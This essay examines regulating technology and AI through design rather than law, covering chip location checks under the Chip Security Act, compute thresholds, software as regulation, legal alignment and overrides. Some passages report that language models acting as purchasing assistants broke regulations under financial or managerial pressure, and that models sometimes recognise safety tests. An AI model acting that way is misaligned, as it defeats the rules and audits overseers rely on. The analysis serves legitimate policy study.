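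How much a fast reply proves about a chip's location depends on where the server is. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. The same reply to a server in Seoul does not rule it out, because Beijing and Shanghai are both within range. Using several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

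Even a perfect result locates only the secret key, so it locates the chip only if the hardware keeps the key inside. The check does not show what the chip is computing or who is using it, and a company in one country can rent computing power in another, legally or illegally. A chip that fails to answer may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off or sitting in a warehouse, so someone still has to go and find out.

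### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025 (U.S. Senate, *S. 1705*, 2025). A week later, eight House members from both parties introduced a House version (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The early House text gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

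Later drafts gave the department more choice. A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed pings as one of several acceptable mechanisms, along with periodic inspections at the buyer's site and periodic certification by an American company that it still controls all the chips. The Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version kept inspections on the list and extended the deadline to one year, as Rehman (2026) shows in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the text specifies "periodic" inspections rather than random or short-notice ones.

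These mechanisms belong to different modalities in Lessig's scheme. A ping changes the chip's architecture, whereas an inspection or a certificate places a legal duty on a company and relies on people to check and report. If the department chose only inspections, the act would take effect without any change to the chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group of American chip companies that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been far more positive in private. According to his account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

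Foster supports the bill and said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. His account still weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, since Nvidia would have to do much of the work. But it does not resolve the complaint that the mandates are untested, because engineers can be confident that they can build a feature without knowing how often it will raise false alarms across a very large number of chips.

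Supporters hope to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always enacts. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, as Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. In November senators were considering adding three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Lawmakers were then still trying to include those bills, so they had not yet settled whether the act would be in the final defence bill.

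### The act under Lessig's two tests

The act does well on transparency, since Congress is debating it in public and anyone can read the drafts. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the version introduced in the House would also require the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms and send Congress an unclassified report, with an optional classified annex. But the transparency test is meant to protect voters, and most of the customers subject to checks on exported chips would be foreigners who can't vote in American elections.

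Those customers can try to buy elsewhere, but their options are limited. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. The comparison is a rough measure of how far Chinese suppliers lag, because a data centre's size also depends on money and electricity.

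Whether the act is over-inclusive depends on the mechanism. A ping reveals a chip's approximate location but nothing about the work it is doing, much like Lessig's certificate that proves a single fact. An inspector who walks through a data centre may see much more, but can also consider the operator's explanation that a missing chip has gone back for repair.

The provision for further mechanisms is a bigger concern. Under the House bill as introduced, the department would have a year to study them and could make them compulsory within two years of finishing the study. A system introduced to stop smuggling could then expand to limit what customers compute, which the smuggling problem does not justify. Lessig had the same worry about the general digital ID. The bill would require the department to prioritize privacy and confidentiality, but a short list of permitted purposes would protect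 customers better.

### SB 1047 and compute thresholds

Lessig has supported a bill that used computing power as a trigger. In August 2024 he and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed an open letter in favour of California's SB 1047, which they called the bare minimum for effective regulation. The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and build in the ability to shut a model down. The shutdown duty was indirect regulation of the kind Lessig had described in 1999, but the compute threshold was not architecture, since it only determined which developers had to comply.

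Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Other governments had set similar thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and an executive order by President Biden, no longer in force, required reports on models above 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended such thresholds, arguing that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. It treated them as a first filter for identifying models that need closer scrutiny.

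One early worry was that fixed compute thresholds would soon catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. The opposite problem, that thresholds miss capable models, has turned out to be at least as serious. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that initial training on large amounts of text once accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide to its abilities. Developers now also improve models a lot through later training in reasoning and by using strong models to teach smaller ones, and regulators often fail to count this compute.

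Anthropic later disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ and no other trigger would have missed them. They needed less computing power mainly because algorithms had improved. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell threefold each year, for instance, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Newsom's objection looks stronger in hindsight, although these models came from a large company that regulators already knew about.

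Anthropic concluded that the threshold should be lower. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026 and expected this to affect it more than most of its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A lower threshold covers more of the important models, but also more that pose little risk, and it will need lowering again as algorithms improve. McCandlish therefore wanted regulators to also consider models' capabilities and how fast AI is speeding up research.

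Regulators could also look at a company's total computing power instead of relying on the size of a single training run. Developers need chips for experiments and for running finished models, and McCandlish still regarded compute as an important foundation of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute among different activities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the share that goes into making models more capable. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies avoid the limit by relabeling capabilities work. Either plan would need auditors with access to a company's records, since chip use alone does not show whether an experiment is meant to improve safety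 or to build a stronger model.

Given Anthropic's figures, the case for controlling chips still holds, but more narrowly. More efficient training makes each smuggled chip more valuable, which is a reason to track chips, but it also makes small clusters more capable. backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that this is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to matter. A government can still find a developer that uses 29,000 chips, and it can slow a rival that needs hundreds of thousands by restricting exports. Showing that nobody is training a dangerous model on 2,900 chips will be much harder.

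## Objections to replacing law with design

If chips cannot connect in large numbers, nobody needs to prosecute people for connecting them. A design that does the whole of a law's work in this way seems to save everyone the trouble of courts and penalties. The case for replacing a law with such a design needs four premises:

1. Somebody can specify the rule exactly, including its exceptions.
2. The system will carry out the rule faithfully.
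3. Preventing a wrong is at least as good as punishing it afterwards.
4. The people affected can see the rule and contest it.

Design can stop people from breaking a rule even when they have a good reason to. This is true even of speed limits, which seem well suited to enforcement by design because they are numbers and cars already measure their speed. Suppose every car has a limiter that holds it to the legal limit. One night a driver is taking a badly bleeding passenger to a hospital 30 kilometres away, along an empty road where the limit is 90 kilometres an hour. The trip takes 20 minutes at the limit and would take 15 at 120. In an ordinary car she can speed and explain herself later. The police may wave her on, a prosecutor may drop the case, and in some countries a court may accept that she had to break the limit to save a life. With the limiter she arrives five minutes later, because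 it holds the car to 90 whatever her reason for speeding.

### Writing the rule down

Automating speed limits requires a decision about how to count offences, even though speeding is usually a strict liability offence, which means that the prosecution has to show only that the driver did it, whatever the reason. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, describes how American researchers asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, using a car's recorded speed on an hour-long commute. The programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one. Police officers rarely face that question, because they stop a car and write one ticket.

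A statute can leave questions open until a case arises, but a program cannot. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, traced this difference to the way software works. Lessig had treated software as a form of architecture. Grimmelmann agreed that both operate automatically, with nobody deciding each case, and that both block an action instead of punishing it. But software is also plastic, meaning that programmers can build almost any rule they can state precisely. A wall stops everybody, while a virtual drinks machine could refuse service only to customers who had once shaken another machine. Grimmelmann therefore counted software as a separate modality of regulation.

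Programmers must therefore decide in advance which facts matter. Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the outcome beforehand, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, which let a judge weigh the circumstances. Grimmelmann argues that software can apply only rules, however intricate. The limiter cannot take a bleeding passenger into account. Its programmers could add an exception for cars that have called an ambulance, but that would not help a driver whose phone has no signal, and they cannot list every emergency.

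Grimmelmann found other differences between law and software. People often ignore the law and settle matters between themselves, and courts stay out until someone complains, but software applies its rule every time. Users can see that a program has refused a request but may be unable to work out the rule it applied. Programs also fail suddenly. A hacker learns within milliseconds whether an attack has succeeded, whereas it can take years to learn whether a legal loophole works, and a judge who finds the result absurd can close it. No clerk was on hand to question the repeated withdrawals from The DAO.

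These objections matter more for some uses of software than for others. Grimmelmann thought that software suited online markets. Buyers and sellers on eBay wanted clear rules for bidding and could arrange delivery between themselves. If the site crashed for long, the goods came to no harm and eBay extended the auctions. He was much warier of digital rights management, the copy-protection software that Lessig had criticised. Fair use is a standard, so software applies it badly. Some customers who moved abroad found that songs they had bought from iTunes stopped playing, although copyright law does not forbid people from taking their music with them. Copy protection was also fragile, because users wanted to break it and needed only one gap to copy a file.

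A speed limiter applies a simple, familiar rule, as the auction software does. Its errors can kill people, and many users would like to disable it, as they would the copy-protection lock.

### Trusting the system to carry it out

Exact specification matters less if a system can exercise judgement. A language model can interpret an instruction to drive no faster than the circumstances justify, and it can consider an injury that no programmer anticipated. But this flexibility leaves engineers much less sure that the system will do what the rule requires.

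Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argue in *When code isn't law* that regulators cannot audit deep learning systems as they audited earlier technologies. Developers adjust a very large set of numbers until the system performs well on training examples, and its behaviour emerges unpredictably from that process instead of being written out by the developers. An inspector can read a speed limiter's source code and find the line that caps the speed, but a trained driving model contains no such line.

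Ordinary programs can be opaque too. Grimmelmann pointed out that the programmers of Deep Blue, a chess computer, could not explain its individual moves. But they had written the rules of chess into it, and could be confident that it would never move a bishop like a knight. A trained model usually acquires its limits in the same uncertain way as its skills. Engineers can restore some certainty by surrounding the model with written code. For example, a trained network might read the road signs while ordinary code caps the car's speed at the posted limit. But if the network mistakes a 30 sign for an 80, the code will cap the speed at 80.

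Judge and colleagues would keep and adapt the traditional remedy of an expert agency, which has worked for aviation and nuclear power. They want a single authority that licenses AI systems, requires companies to disclose their training data and how they built their models, and can intervene quickly. They also call for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. In their view, governments should contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into designs that engineers can prove safe. An agency could start on licensing and disclosure at once, since neither requires anyone to understand a network's internal workings. Formal verification is more demanding and raises Grimmelmann's difficulty again, because a proof needs an exact specification and nobody has one for "reasonable in an emergency".

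Developers might instead train models to follow the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey this approach, which they call legal alignment, in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. Developers build respect for the law into the AI system itself, which differs from regulating AI companies. A model that markets a product would avoid claims that would be fraudulent if a person made them, whether or not fraud law applies to machines. Developers could also adapt the methods judges use to interpret unclear rules, or borrow legal concepts to make AI systems more trustworthy.

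The bleeding passenger's survival could depend on how a model interprets the law. A model that follows the text of the speed limit will hold the car at 90, but one that follows the limit's purpose of preventing deaths may go faster. Somebody also has to decide which country's law a model should follow. Kolt and colleagues describe such choices without settling them. They present legal alignment as a minimum standard for conduct that does not replace regulation. They value it mainly for its legitimacy, since law in a democracy ideally comes from public, accountable institutions, whereas companies usually write the policies they train their models to follow.

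*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that putting a regulation in a model's instructions was not enough to secure reliable compliance. It tested twelve language models acting as purchasing assistants for a business, and compliance varied by 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions. Financial incentives and demands from managers each produced large failures. Stating the penalty could backfire by turning the obligation into a cost-benefit calculation that favoured breaking the rule. Some models treated the regulation as binding however the researchers worded it, so reliable compliance may be achievable. The experiment did not train any model on law, so it did not test the central proposal of legal alignment.

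Kolt and colleagues note that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested for safety, so even good test results would not fully replace an audit.

Companies face the same choice between rules and standards when they write policies for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. A company can fill such a document with detailed rules, or it can state principles and rely on the model's judgement. Grimmelmann thought software could not apply standards at all. A model that can apply them is more likely to let the driver speed up, but an auditor will find it harder to check whether it judged well than whether it followed a detailed rule.

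### Preventing and punishing

Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, would worry even about a limiter that recognised every emergency. He studies control that makes violations impossible, which he calls technological management. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) discusses his example of a golf club that can either penalise players who drive carts off the path or buy carts that satellite positioning keeps on it. Under the penalty, players have to think about the rule and decide whether to respect it, but the new carts remove that decision. Brownsword concludes that under such a control people learn only what they can do, and no longer what they ought to do.

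On this view, a driver who slows down for the sake of pedestrians deserves credit only if the car could have gone faster. The same reasoning applies to laws that people ought to break. In 1955 Rosa Parks could refuse to give up her seat on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, because the driver had to ask her for it. She could not have refused if the seats had locked automatically. Her refusal led to her arrest, which set off a boycott, and a federal court struck down the city's bus segregation the following year.

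The point about credit is weak where other people bear the risk. A pedestrian has no reason to accept a greater chance of death so that drivers can show restraint. The point about disobedience is much harder to answer, because a government that can adjust limiters remotely could also stop every car on its way to a demonstration.

One reply to these objections is that some harms are too grave to leave to punishment afterwards. If someone uses an AI system to help release a deadly pathogen, punishment will not bring back the dead, and no company could pay the damages. A penalty helps in such cases only if it deters people beforehand, and it cannot deter a machine. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI systems do not respond to sanctions and that law is losing its power to restrain them. This argument identifies a real limit on punishment but goes too far, because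 courts can still punish the people who build and deploy the systems.

Harm can be prevented without a technical lock, however. In *Lex Reformatica*, a foreword to a collection of articles on technology law, Katyal (2022) also favours remedies that come before the harm. Licensing and inspection are such remedies, and they keep an official involved who can listen to an explanation. Locks that rely on AI create a further problem. Guenther points out in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that if governments use AI to perfect compliance with the law, the regulation of AI will itself depend on AI.

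### Seeing and contesting the rule

Lessig's transparency test is whether people know that the government is regulating them. The driver may know exactly who ordered the speed limiter and still have no way to contest it. She also cannot follow Post's advice to buy elsewhere if every car has one.

Mireille Hildebrandt, a scholar of law and technology, thinks that law offers this chance to argue because it is written text. In Ződi and Bódig's account of her view, texts need interpretation, and people can disagree about what they mean. A motorist might dispute whether a temporary limit still applied after the roadworks had ended. Code bypasses interpretation by turning information into behaviour without anyone having to agree on a meaning. COHUBICOL, a research project that builds on her work, describes law in its present form as made possible by language, text and the printing press. Hildebrandt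 adds that technology can constrain people even if nobody meant it to, in which case they may have no author to complain to.

Chesterman (2022) argues that for some questions, the answer may matter less than how and why someone reached it, and whom the public can hold to account. However, a right to argue is worth less to people who cannot afford to use it. Lessig himself complained that fair use in America "simply means the right to hire a lawyer", a remark Grimmelmann quotes in fairness to those who prefer clear rules.

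Hildebrandt's remedy is "legal protection by design", which means building opportunities to contest a decision into the technology. For the bleeding passenger, the most useful feature would be an override. Grimmelmann discussed proposals for an "escape hatch" in copy protection, which would let users openly exceed the software's limits and be judged under the law for doing so. A car could have a button that lifts the limit, records the time and place, and alerts the police. The driver would then have to justify herself, as she would today. The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, but drivers may exceed the suggested speed and switch the system off.

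People also need to feel safe using an override. *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) proposes that hospitals shield doctors from liability when they overrule a flawed AI recommendation. Because doctors may defer to a recommendation that sounds confident, the software should also require them to justify agreeing with it.

Notice and appeal help with less urgent problems, but not when someone has 15 minutes to reach a hospital. A car could notify the driver that it has slowed down because its map shows a school, and she could appeal by proving that the school closed years ago. Whoever hears the appeal must have the power to correct the map.

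An override also becomes more dangerous as the possible harm grows. Some drivers will press the button without an emergency, and the authorities will have to catch and punish them. That is tolerable for speeding, but if the button unlocked a chip built to block dangerous training runs, a single false claim of an emergency could cause the disaster the lock was meant to prevent. Requiring a second person to approve each override in advance would be safer, though slower, and would restore human judgement before the harm rather than after it.

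### Whether code will supersede law

The legal theorist William Lucy had announced the "death of law", and an article of his prompted Ződi and Bódig to write theirs, though they did not intend it as a response to that thesis. Lucy argued that modern law treats people as identical abstract persons, judges them by general standards and accepts only a limited range of excuses. Technological management does none of these things, so he expected this kind of law to die out as technological management spreads.

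Ződi and Bódig argue that technological management moves legal duties from some people to others. Once the golf club buys its new carts, the players have no rule to follow, but the people who set the carts' boundaries do. Every such system has people who design it, own it and profit from it, and the state can regulate them through ordinary property and commercial law. Ződi and Bódig therefore reject Brownsword's claim that technological management does not tell anyone what they ought to do.

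They also think that the change is less novel than it looks. Lucy's account fits crime, contract and negligence, where the law mostly leaves people to decide how to comply. But much modern law consists of compliance regulations, which set out in detail what people must do. For example, a regulation may require the owner of a building to install a certain type of fire alarm, whereas a duty to take reasonable care would leave the owner some choice of precautions. Governments began to protect factory workers with such regulations in the nineteenth century and greatly expanded their use from the 1960s. Because many of these regulations already read like checklists, programmers can turn them into code fairly easily.

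The authors do not expect the adjustment to go smoothly. Regulators are short of money and expertise, which makes technical solutions tempting, and they often depend on the companies they oversee. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, for instance, placed special duties on 22 services run by six companies. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to handle complaints and give reasons for their decisions, but largely lets the platforms decide how much freedom of expression their users have.

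They answer that predictions of code's total domination are "premature at best". Law can absorb technological management as it absorbed earlier kinds of detailed regulation, although nothing guarantees that public authorities will keep a reasonable balance between the two. They would rather see scholars work on designing institutions than debate whether code is a new kind of norm.

This argument is convincing for the speed limiter, since an identifiable manufacturer and ministry are responsible for it, but less so for trained models. Ződi and Bódig concede that their argument would fail if nobody bore responsibility for what a system does, and they dismiss as hypothetical Lucy's suggestion that human agency may fade from such systems. Judge and colleagues give the suggestion some support, since developers do not choose a trained model's behaviour in detail. But developers do choose what to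 train, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it, and a legislature can hold them responsible for those decisions. If the bleeding passenger dies, the family can sue the manufacturer for leaving out an override, and a judge can hear the argument that the driver could not make to the car.
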